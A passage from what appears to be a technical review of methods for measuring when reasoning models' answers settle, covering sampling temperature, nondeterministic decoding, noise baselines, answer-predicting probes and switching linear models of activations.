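Lowering the temperature quickly makes a lopsided answer distribution near-certain, but a close one stays close until the temperature is very low. If an experimenter samples one forced answer at each of 20 cuts and the distribution never changes, a question whose two answers split 60/40 at *T* = 1 has 9.1 expected switches from noise at that temperature and 8.5 at *T* = 0.6. For a question that splits 90/10 at *T* = 1, the expected number falls from 3.4 to 0.9. The first question therefore switches about 2.7 times as often as the second at *T* = 1 and about nine times as often at *T* = 0.6. Lowering the temperature can thus make a continuum of questions look more like two separate groups.

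Greedy decoding is the zero-temperature limit of sampling. It hides some near-ties between answers and turns others into complete switches from one answer to another. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model is compared with a compressed copy of itself, changing the temperature changes the distance between their probability distributions but not where their greedy choices differ.

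The calculation doesn't carry over to answers of several tokens, because the program applies the temperature to each token separately. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, and its forced answer to the train question is 135 with probability 45%, 115 with 30% and 110 with 25%. All three begin with 1. The second digit is then 1 with probability 55% and 3 with 45%, so greedy decoding picks 1 and produces 115, although 135 is the most probable answer. A moderate temperature also reduces 135's lead over 115. At *T* = 1, the model gives 135 one and a half times as often as 115, but at *T* = 0.6 only 1.24 times as often. With free continuations, the temperature acts on every token of the remaining reasoning, so its effect on the final answers can be found only by sampling them.

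Experimenters should report more than a single answer label at each truncation point. For single-token answers, they can report the probability of every option, which requires no sampling. For longer answers, they can sample many times and report how often each answer appears, after grouping different ways of writing the same answer. Multiplying token probabilities gives the exact probability of one string, such as "115", but misses equivalent answers such as "115 minutes" or "1 hour 55".

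### Why temperature zero isn't fully repeatable

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up thousands of numbers for every token, so a different order can slightly change the scores.

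*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the changing order of addition to parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab quoted this explanation and argued that it is incomplete, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets identical results. The usual cause is a change in the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. The software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is.

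Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-235B write 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

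Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to MATH-500 problems differed between setups, compared with 2.2% with the more precise 32-bit format FP32. In one example, one setup chose "know" as the next word, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have", while another chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

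Different text often leads to the same answer. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across the 12 setups. If each problem varied independently, about 54 of the 500 problems (11%) would be right on one setup and wrong on another. That is far less than 90%, but it is a lot for a procedure that many researchers treat as noise-free.

The paper's most quoted figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024, again for the DeepSeek model in BF16. This is probably a little high. A model with an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems would show about this much spread, but some problems are surely easier than others, which would reduce it. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 setups, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 6.5 to 15.5 points.

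### Numerical error and near-ties

Most individual tokens stay the same when responses are batched. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched responses from five models with a deterministic reference, counting only the steps before the two texts first diverged. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, with a rate of 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. At that rate, if the changes were spread evenly, about 91% of texts would diverge within the first 500 tokens, so even a small risk per token makes a long trace hard to reproduce.

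A forced answer of one option letter has only one token that can change, so at the same rate numerical error would alter about one label in 200. Most of the changes would occur at near-ties, as they did in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, a 16-bit format, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which means the probability was split 51.2/48.8 or closer between the two tokens. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing.

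BF16 is less precise than FP16, and its errors were eight times as large. In a comparison on one GPU, 320 tokens changed with BF16, 45 with FP16 and none with FP32. About one BF16 step in a thousand had an error of 0.375 or more in the gap between the top two scores, which is enough to reverse a 59/41 split between them.

Near-ties don't seem to explain every change, though. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Chu and colleagues found that the token from the other run was among the top two candidates in only 70% of cases and outside the top 50 in about 10%. Rounding error in a single step seems unlikely to change the ranking that much, so something else may have contributed to those cases.

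Numerical noise can depend on the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching in BF16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps when the text was 384 tokens long and the batch size was 8 or 16. With a batch size of 32, it didn't change the gap at any step, and the same was true at 512 tokens for every batch size they tried. They tested only one model on one GPU, but an experimenter who forces answers from longer and longer prefixes could have numerical noise at some lengths and none at others, and mistake the difference for a change in how the model is working.

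Many programs store their calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them. Thinking Machines Lab explain that the order of addition can depend on whether the program reuses these calculations for the earlier tokens in a prefix or repeats them. A forced answer taken while the model is writing may therefore differ slightly from one taken later from the saved text.

The simplest precaution is to save the tokens of the original trace and take every prefix from that copy, because generating the trace again may produce different sentences, even with greedy decoding. To make the forced answers repeatable too, the experimenter can turn off batching and process one request at a time, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues note in *LLM-42* that this makes a server much slower. They instead keep the batches and check the tokens afterwards. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang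 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another approach, in which SGLang, a program for running language models, adds numbers in a fixed order.

Sending requests one at a time to someone else's server may not make the answers repeatable. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, asked Qwen3-8B the same 200 MATH-500 problems twice with greedy decoding. The answers to 16 problems changed between right and wrong when 64 requests ran at once, and the answers to 4 still changed when requests ran one at a time. Xu and colleagues suggest that the server may have been combining their requests with other customers'.

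### Identical text and identical probabilities

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between getting exactly the same output every time and getting the same distribution of outputs. The distribution matters more for questions about answering modes. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 50.0% and 49.9%. Software that always adds numbers in the same order will produce the first answer on every run, even though the two probabilities are still nearly equal.

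Conversely, two setups can produce different texts on nearly every question and still reach each answer equally often. Yuan and colleagues' results with random sampling seem to fit this pattern. They sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem on six setups. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of average accuracy across setups was 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision.

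But ordinary sampling noise would produce about the same amount of variation. If the model had either an 11% or an 89% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, its accuracy averaged over 16 samples per problem would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With 64 samples, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points, and the reported values are 0.37 for BF16 and 0.74 for FP32. Rounding may have changed which responses the model wrote without changing how often it was right.

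Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic software harms language models because it reduces a distribution of outputs to a single one. This is a fair criticism of relying on one greedy answer, but not of fixed-order addition, which works just as well with random sampling. An experimenter can use both to draw random samples that anyone can reproduce.

Rounding can occasionally shift the probabilities by a meaningful amount. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, found that changing the batch size moved token scores by up to 0.94. If one of two tied answers rose by that much and the other stayed the same, the split would go from 50/50 to 72/28. This example uses the largest change they saw, and the split would shift less if both scores moved in the same direction, but the possibility is a good reason to use the same batch size at every prefix.

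### Comparing a change with ordinary disagreement

To tell whether a change in conditions has altered an answer, an experimenter needs to know how often the answer changes when the conditions stay the same. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) builds an experiment around this comparison. It studies a question-answering system that looks up documents before it replies, and tests whether giving the system more documents to search changes its answers. The experiment did not truncate reasoning, but its design would work well for studies that do.

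They asked each of 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, twice with a small collection of documents and twice with a larger one. A second model, which was not told which collection the answers came from, judged whether each pair of answers to a question meant the same thing. Each question had two pairs in which both answers used the same collection and four in which they used different ones.

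Answers from different conditions disagreed 21.1% of the time, but answers from the same condition already disagreed 10.9% of the time. Ning and Li call the difference, 10.25 percentage points, "excess answer churn". This is the calculation described earlier for two wordings of a request, and its result is zero on average if the answer distribution hasn't changed.

They also applied a stricter rule to individual questions, counting an answer as changed only if the two answers within each condition agreed and all four pairs across conditions disagreed. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered "Devastator" both times with the small collection and "Executor" both times with the large one. By this rule, the answer changed for 40 of the 400 questions, and for 5 of 200 in a second set, TriviaQA.

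Under a fixed distribution with two answers, the strict rule requires two draws of one answer in the first condition and two draws of the other in the second. The chance of this is 2*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is much lower than the chance that a single pair differs.

| Unchanged distribution | One answer per condition differs | Strict rule, two answers per condition | Strict rule, five answers per condition |
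|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 70/30 | 42% | 8.8% | 0.08% |
| 90/10 | 18% | 1.6% | 0.001% |

The strict rule removes most false changes, but with only two answers per condition it still lets some through. The rate at which answers from the same condition disagree limits how many of the 40 changes could be false. False changes are most common relative to these disagreements when a question's answers are split evenly between two options. Two answers to such a question disagree half the time, and noise triggers the rule an eighth of the time, so the rate of false changes can be at most a quarter of the rate of disagreement. The disagreement rate was 10.9%, so noise could produce false changes on at most 2.7% of the 400 questions, or about 11. At least 29 of the 40 changes are therefore probably real, although the data can't show which ones. For TriviaQA, where answers from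 the same condition disagreed 3.25% of the time, noise would produce at most one or two of the five changes.

Ning and Li also report that the 40 strict changes account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of excess churn. A strict change scores the maximum of 1 by definition, and noise produces the same imbalance. If every question had an unchanged 70/30 distribution, strict changes would contribute 8.8 points and the other questions would total about −8.8. The imbalance therefore does not show that there are two modes, with a small group of questions changing completely while the rest stay the same.

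### Applying the design to two prefixes

In a truncation experiment, the two conditions would be two prefixes of the same trace. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Save the original trace and choose the prefixes before looking at any answers.
2. Sample several answers from each prefix, alternating between the two so that changes on the server affect both equally. All of them should be forced answers, or all of them free continuations.
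3. Calculate the excess churn and average it over many questions.

Suppose the experimenter samples ten forced answers before the third sentence of the train example and ten after it. Before it, 135 appears eight times and 115 twice, and after it the counts are reversed. Within each prefix, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers differ, or 36%. Between the two prefixes, 68 of 100 pairs differ, which is 32 percentage points more. If both prefixes had the same distribution of answers, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

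This is reasonable evidence for a single pair of prefixes chosen in advance, but the chance of a false alarm grows over a whole trace. With 20 cuts there are 19 neighbouring pairs. If the answer probabilities stay at 70/30 throughout, the strict rule with two answers per cut would produce an average of 1.7 false changes per trace. Five answers per cut would reduce this to about 0.02.

Requiring more answers to agree also hides real changes. If the distribution goes from 90/10 to 10/90, the strict rule detects it 66% of the time with two answers per prefix, but only 35% of the time with five. Comparing the full counts is better because it keeps a set of ten answers even if one differs. The strict rule is most useful for finding clear examples to read.

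### Sharing the same random draws

Using the same random numbers at both prefixes also reduces noise. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives the answer 135 if the number is below the probability of 135. If that probability is 70% at one prefix and 60% at the next, the same draw gives different answers only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. With separate draws, the answers would differ 46% of the time. Sharing the draws reduces the variance of the estimated change to a fifth, so the experimenter needs only a fifth as many samples for the same precision.

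Using the same random draw at every cut can also create false stability. If the distribution stays at 70/30 across all 20 cuts, the trajectory never switches and looks settled, even though a new draw would have a 30% chance of giving the less likely answer. Each repeat therefore needs its own random draw, which the experimenter can then use at every cut.

With more than two answers, using the same random draw for both runs can change the answer more often than the shift in probabilities requires. Suppose the probabilities of three answers go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, so ten percentage points move from the first answer to the third. If the program assigns each answer a range between 0 and 1 in that order, the boundaries move from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.7. A shared draw then gives different answers 20% of the time, twice the minimum of 10%.

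Khanbayov and Kurban measured how much such details affect variance. They compared two rules that restrict a model to its more probable tokens when it samples. Their best method makes the model write the same token under both rules whenever the draw falls on a token that both allow. On school maths problems with Qwen3-1.7B, this gave a variance 3.8 times lower than just asking both versions the same questions. Sharing a draw as described above gave 2.0 times the variance of the best method. Setting the same random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, gave 3.9 times the variance of the best method, so it was apparently no better than using separate random numbers.

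The study compared two sampling rules on the same prompt, where the model's probabilities are identical until the texts diverge. Two prefixes of a reasoning trace can give different probabilities for the very next token, so free continuations would probably diverge sooner and benefit less from shared draws. Single-token forced answers don't need shared draws because the experimenter can read their probabilities directly. Sharing draws is most promising for short answers of several tokens.

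### Running the analysis when nothing has changed

An experimenter can also measure noise by running the whole analysis on a case where no real change is possible. This measured null includes effects that formulas may leave out, such as rounding and errors in extracting answers. Xu and colleagues used this approach to study whether models improve when they train on their own answers. They tested a copy of Qwen3-8B without this training several times and counted how many problems it appeared to learn or forget.

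Of 1,163 maths problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard, 18.9% changed between solved and unsolved with one greedy answer per problem, compared with 0.8% with 128 samples per problem. Part of the improvement comes from a rule that ignores small changes. A problem had to rise to about 59% correct to become solved, or fall below about 41% to become unsolved, and between those values it kept its previous status. A similar rule for answer trajectories would not count a drift from 51/49 to 49/51 as a switch.

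Another of their results shows why one measurement of the null isn't enough. Some studies credit training with a new ability if a model solves a problem at least once in 128 attempts after failing every attempt before training. By this measure, the untrained model gained the ability to solve 7 of 25 difficult problems between two tests. Such gains can occur by chance. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 53% of the time, and will solve it at least once in the next 128 attempts 47% of the time.

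All seven problems had exactly one correct answer in the second test, so requiring two correct answers reduced the false gains in that comparison to zero. The rule worked less well on other comparisons, because Xu and colleagues had chosen the threshold to fit one set of random results. They had tested the untrained model 11 times, which allowed 110 comparisons if either test of a pair could come first. Across all 110, the stricter rule still found false gains in 5.8% of the problems the model had failed in the first test of the pair.

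The equivalent for truncated reasoning would be to collect two or more separate sets of answers at every cut and compare them as if they came from neighbouring cuts. Any switches between sets from the same cut must be noise. Every cut needs its own sets because noise depends on how close the answers are, which can change along the trace. If the experimenter uses greedy decoding, running it twice on the saved prefixes will show how many labels change through numerical error alone.

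### When separate runs agree on a wrong answer

Requiring separate runs to agree filters out occasional mistakes, as calculated earlier, but not a mistake that the model usually makes. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 80% of its runs and the right one in the other 20%, then when three runs agree, their answer is wrong 98.5% of the time.

Reasoning may make such repeated mistakes more common among the errors that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sampled eight responses to each problem in five question sets from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were identical more often with thinking on. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA-Diamond.

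Models make fewer mistakes when they reason, so the two rates cover different problems, and the problems they still get wrong might have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi checked this by including only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The rate was still higher with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The problem sets were small and many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but all nine are unlikely to be in the same direction by chance.

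These results cover only final answers, so they don't show when the wrong answers converge. One wrong answer may be the most likely from the start and become more so, or separate traces may begin with different answers and gradually reach the same mistake. Scalena and colleagues found overlapping wrong guesses, which suggests that some of the convergence happens early. An experimenter could test this by sampling several traces of each problem, forcing answers at the same token counts in all of them, and measuring how often the wrong answers coincide at each point.

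## Evidence from the model's internal activations

Forced answers and free continuations show only what a model writes. Two prefixes could lead to the same answers in the same proportions even if the model's internal states differ, and only the activations could reveal that difference. Researchers have looked for such differences by training small classifiers to predict the model's upcoming answer from its activations, and by fitting statistical models in which the activations switch between a few hidden states.

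### Predicting the final answer with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. If a simple probe can predict the model's answers to new questions, the activations must contain information about those answers in a form that is easy to extract.

*Reasoning Theater* trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which usually takes several steps of reasoning. The probes learned from random prefixes of MMLU-Redux traces to predict the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

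A linear probe, which reads the activations at a single token, correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 32% of the time, averaged over all positions in the MMLU-Redux traces. An attention probe, which combines activations from earlier tokens using learned weights, was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 68% of the time on GPQA-Diamond without further training.

The researchers trained a second attention probe on random labels to check that the first wasn't solving the questions itself, and it scored 28%, about chance. But random labels contain nothing to learn, so even a probe that could solve every question would have scored about the same. The probe's simplicity is better evidence that it wasn't solving the questions, since a weighted combination of activations can't do much reasoning.

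The researchers compared the probe with two other predictions from the same prefixes. For one, the model was forced to answer with a single option letter. For the other, Gemini-2.5-Flash read the prefix and predicted which option the model would finally choose, or answered "N/A" if it couldn't tell. The researchers call the reasoning performative when the probe and the forced answer already match the final answer but Gemini-2.5-Flash can't yet identify it.

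A probe trained on final answers estimates how likely each answer is if the model keeps reasoning, so it can disagree with a forced answer for the reasons described earlier. This seems to have happened in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the second half of their MMLU-Redux traces, forced answers became less accurate predictors of the final answer, but the probe could still predict it. The researchers suggest that the forced answers relied too heavily on whatever the model was calculating at the time, which would be an elicitation effect like the one in Dalton's addition problems.

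### Easy questions, hard questions and the space between

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer both predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. To summarize this, the researchers measured the difference in how fast accuracy rose over the trace for each pair of methods. A value of 0 means both rose at the same rate.

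| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |

One of the easy questions is about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the final answer a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

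Some of the gap on easy questions arises because the reader is instructed not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. Another strong model could predict many of DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions by answering them itself. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same prefixes and final answers as the probe. If that classifier did equally well from the question alone, the probe's early success would mostly show that the questions were easy.

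The two benchmarks could show two distinct modes or only two ranges of difficulty. The table contains an intermediate case, GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, and results across model sizes also include intermediate values. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, 64% for the 7-billion one, 72% and 73% for the next two sizes, and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. Some probes for the distilled models trained badly, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show no sign of a sudden change between modes.

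The starting probabilities alone would also produce much of the contrast, because MMLU-Redux has more answers that start near certainty, and those answers have little room to move.

Benchmark averages can't distinguish a mixture of fully settled and fully open questions from a smooth range, because both can produce the same average curve. A better test would match questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond by the probe's starting probability, say between 60% and 70%, and compare how the answers change afterwards. If they change in the same way in both groups, knowing the benchmark doesn't help predict the changes once the starting probability is known. If many of the MMLU-Redux answers stay fixed while the GPQA-Diamond answers jump, difficulty as measured by that probability doesn't fully explain the difference.

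The researchers separated out the most stable traces, in which the probe assigned the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces and 124 of GPT-OSS-120B's 514. But a 90% cut-off would divide any continuum into two groups, and the counts don't show whether there is a gap around the cut-off.

### Backtracking and changes in the probe's prediction

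Turning points, such as writing "Wait" or going back on an earlier step, were less frequent in the traces where DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had consistently high confidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled three kinds: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's consistently high-confidence traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

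The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes the stronger claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038, which implies that the high-confidence traces contained about 28% of all steps and 15% of the turning points. The other traces contained most of the turning points, but also most of the steps. When the model's likely answer hardly changes, it still writes such phrases nearly half as often as it does in the other traces.

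The timing is even less clear. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, then checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a change as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. The results for GPT-OSS-120B also differed between the two benchmarks, and many of the patterns changed with the size of the window or the threshold.

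Differences between questions could produce even the positive result. Traces that stay above 90% have the fewest turning points, and they can't contain a 20-point change, so all their steps fall into the comparison group. A better test should compare steps within each trace, by moving the recorded changes to random positions in the same trace and checking whether turning points still follow them as often.

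Individual traces do contain convincing revisions. On a question about Python 3, the probe's probability for an option that would be right in Python 2 rose to about 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 generated text about the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. A switching mode would produce this kind of change, but a decisive sentence could also cause it without any change of mode.

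### Saving tokens without separate modes

The probes are useful for stopping early because their probabilities are well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1. When one of these probes gives an answer about 90%, that answer is correct about 90% of the time. Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater* gives the following results, with 95% confidence as the stopping rule for DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of the original accuracy kept |
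|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 100.8% figure reflects a difference of about one question on a test set of 157. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, while its main text gives 68% and 50%. The stopping threshold explains at least part of the gap between these figures, because the 50% comes from stopping at 80% confidence.

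These savings don't require two modes. If the probability of an answer rises gradually and the probe tracks it accurately, stopping at 95% still saves the text the model would have written after that point.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A model does a great deal of computation for every token it reads, so it may solve a problem while processing the question, before it writes anything. Its answer would then be stable from the first truncation point, and the written trace would look like an explanation added to a settled answer, even though the model had reasoned its way to that answer.

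In *Reasoning Theater*, the best probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux questions clearly better than chance while the model was still processing the question. Some information about the answer was therefore available before the model had written any reasoning.

If more capable models can do more of this work internally, they should have a larger share of stable trajectories without any new answering mode. A stronger model may need no written reasoning for a problem that takes a weaker one thirty sentences. The larger DeepSeek models' final answers are predictable earlier on the same questions, which fits this explanation, but these models may just remember more facts. Problems with newly generated numbers would help distinguish the two explanations, because the models could not have memorized the answers.

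The model could also continue unwritten reasoning while it writes about something else, so its answer would change at an unrelated sentence. Ballon and colleagues found that random tokens did little to improve forced answers, so extra length alone was not enough in the models they tested. A more direct test would replace one passage of a trace with neutral text of the same length and run the probe again. If the probe's prediction still changed as before, the passage's content can't have been responsible.

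### Models that switch between hidden states

Some researchers have tried to describe how the activations change from sentence to sentence, rather than predict the answer. A simple analogy is a room with a heater that turns on and off. The temperature moves towards one value when the heater is on and another when it is off. Someone with only the temperature record could estimate both values and work out when the heater was running.

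A switching linear model does the same for activations. Let *z*ₜ be a list of numbers that summarizes the activations at the end of sentence *t*. If the hidden state is *k*, the model predicts

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₖ*z*ₜ + *b*ₖ + noise,

where *A*ₖ and *b*ₖ are a matrix and a vector specific to that state. A table of probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to every other. The software estimates all of these from the data, along with the most likely state at each sentence.

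The researcher still has to choose the number of states. More states always fit the training data at least as well, so a common method is to minimize the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which adds a penalty for every extra parameter:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × log(number of observations).

This guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't test whether anything switches. For the smooth curve *y* = *x*² between −1 and 1, a single straight line explains none of the variation, while two lines that meet in the middle explain 94%. With enough data, BIC would choose two or more lines, although the curve has no hidden states.

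### Four states in eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching linear model to about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight language models. They reduced the activations to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance. A single linear model explained 51% of the variation in the next sentence's activations. Its errors formed several clusters, and BIC and a similar criterion favoured four states. The four-state model explained 68% on held-out traces.

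A separate comparison isolates the effect of switching better, because both models use the same 40 dimensions. The one-state model explained 58% and the four-state model explained 74%. The improvement is substantial, but it could arise in several ways without the language model switching between modes.

The most obvious explanation for the several states is that the data came from different language models. When Carson and Reisizadeh trained a switching model on Llama-2-70B's maths traces, it explained 73% of the variation in Llama's traces on the same task and 65% on another task, but only 48% in Mistral-7B's maths traces. If each language model has its own dynamics, a switching model fitted to their combined data would need several states even if no trace ever switched between them.

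With this much data, an additional cluster can also lower BIC by improving the fit only slightly. Each additional cluster in 40 dimensions has 861 parameters when covariances are unrestricted. With 40,000 transitions, adding one lowers BIC if it makes the observed errors more than about 12% more probable on average. Any departure from a bell-shaped distribution could allow that much improvement.

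The data preparation may also have made changes look more abrupt. Carson and Reisizadeh removed transitions in which the activations moved very little, which are the kind a gradual process would produce. Their traces were also short, averaging about four transitions each, so they had little opportunity to see a state persist.

Held-out data helps only if the software infers each state without using the sentence it has to predict. Carson and Reisizadeh used the forward–backward method, which normally uses later sentences as well as earlier ones. If it did so here, the fit would look better than a real forecast. As an extreme example, suppose someone labels random draws from a bell curve as above or below average, then "predicts" each draw using the average of its group. The labels would explain 64% of the variance, even though the draws were unpredictable. Repeating the analysis with the sentences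 in random order would have helped to check for this, but they report no such control.

The part of Carson and Reisizadeh's work most relevant to changing answers is a separate experiment on misinformation. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT write traces of about 50 sentences and inserted misleading prompts at planned points in some of them. After each sentence, they measured the probability that the model would call a false claim true, which amounts to forcing an answer. The probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. They then fitted a model with three states, for rejecting the claim, being undecided and accepting it. It predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the claim, while a linear model reached 55% and a small neural network 68%.

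This connects hidden states to whether answers hold or change, but the researchers caused the changes by adding text. The dataset also mixed traces with and without misinformation, which alone could produce two clusters of scores. As the earlier log-odds example showed, even when evidence rises steadily, the probability is near 0 or 1 most of the time.

### Persistent states after reasoning training

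Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran more controls in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained for reasoning. They took the activations at each sentence's last token and compressed them with CEBRA, an encoder that learns to give neighbouring sentences similar coordinates. They then fitted switching linear models and chose the number of states by BIC.

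Adding a few states improved the predictions, but adding more helped little. The best fit generally used more states for the reasoning models than for their base versions. The most consistent difference was in the transition probabilities, which were further from random switching in all four reasoning models. States did not always last longer in the reasoning models.

The controls address several simpler explanations:

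- **Correct answers:** The researchers kept only the GSM8K problems that both versions of a model had solved. States in the reasoning version of Qwen-14B still lasted 8.7 sentences on average, compared with 2.9 in the base version. For Qwen-1.5B, the figures were 4.7 and 2.2.
- **The encoder:** CEBRA might create persistence by pulling neighbouring sentences together, so they retrained it on pairs of sentences that weren't neighbours. The reasoning models still had more persistent states in all 12 combinations of model and question set.
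- **Sentence order:** When they shuffled the sentences within each trace, the switching model went from predicting better than a single linear model to predicting worse.
- **State labels:** When they kept the fitted equations but randomly exchanged the states they belonged to, the predictions also got worse.

The shuffling result shows that sentence order matters, which rules out a fixed set of clusters that the model visits at random. But shuffling would disrupt a smooth drift just as thoroughly. The last control has the same limitation. In the example of the curve, exchanging the two lines would make the fit much worse, even though the curve has no distinct states. A stronger control would be to generate artificial traces from a single smooth process with similar overall movement, run the whole analysis on them and count the states it finds.

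The gains from switching were also small, and they don't clearly support the paper's main claim. On GSM8K and MATH-500, switching explained 3.5 to 11.6 percentage points more of the variation than a single linear model did. In all six comparisons, the gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model. If reasoning training creates richer switching between states, one would expect the reasoning model to gain more.

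### What the states correspond to

To interpret the states, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role, such as planning, calculating or checking. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Another state contained most of the sentences that stated a final answer.

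The states therefore seem to track what kind of sentence the model is writing. They don't behave like a stable answering mode, which should last from the point where the answer settles until the end of the trace. These states usually last a few sentences before others replace them. A model can also check its work before its answer settles or long afterward. Harrasse and colleagues relate the states to the kind of sentence and to correctness, but don't compare them with forced answers or with answers from free continuations.

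In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) looked for states across the layers of a network within each reasoning step. They chose the number of states by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. This score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method always finds at least two states.

Chang and colleagues also related the states to correct and incorrect traces, but their text labels come a little closer to capturing changes of answer. Incorrect traces with at least 100 steps first stated a final answer 28% of the way through and had a median of eight separate passages stating one. Shorter incorrect traces first did so 58% of the way through and had a median of three such passages. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of two kinds of failure, overthinking and committing too early. However, longer traces have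 more room for repeated statements, and the count doesn't show whether the answer changed, since a model that states 115 eight times has a count of eight but a stable answer.

An experimenter could easily test the states directly by forcing an answer after every sentence in the same traces and checking whether the hidden state predicts a coming switch better than the current answer probabilities and the sentence's role do. If it adds nothing, the states may describe the text well but not how the answer forms.

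### Reading a state and changing it

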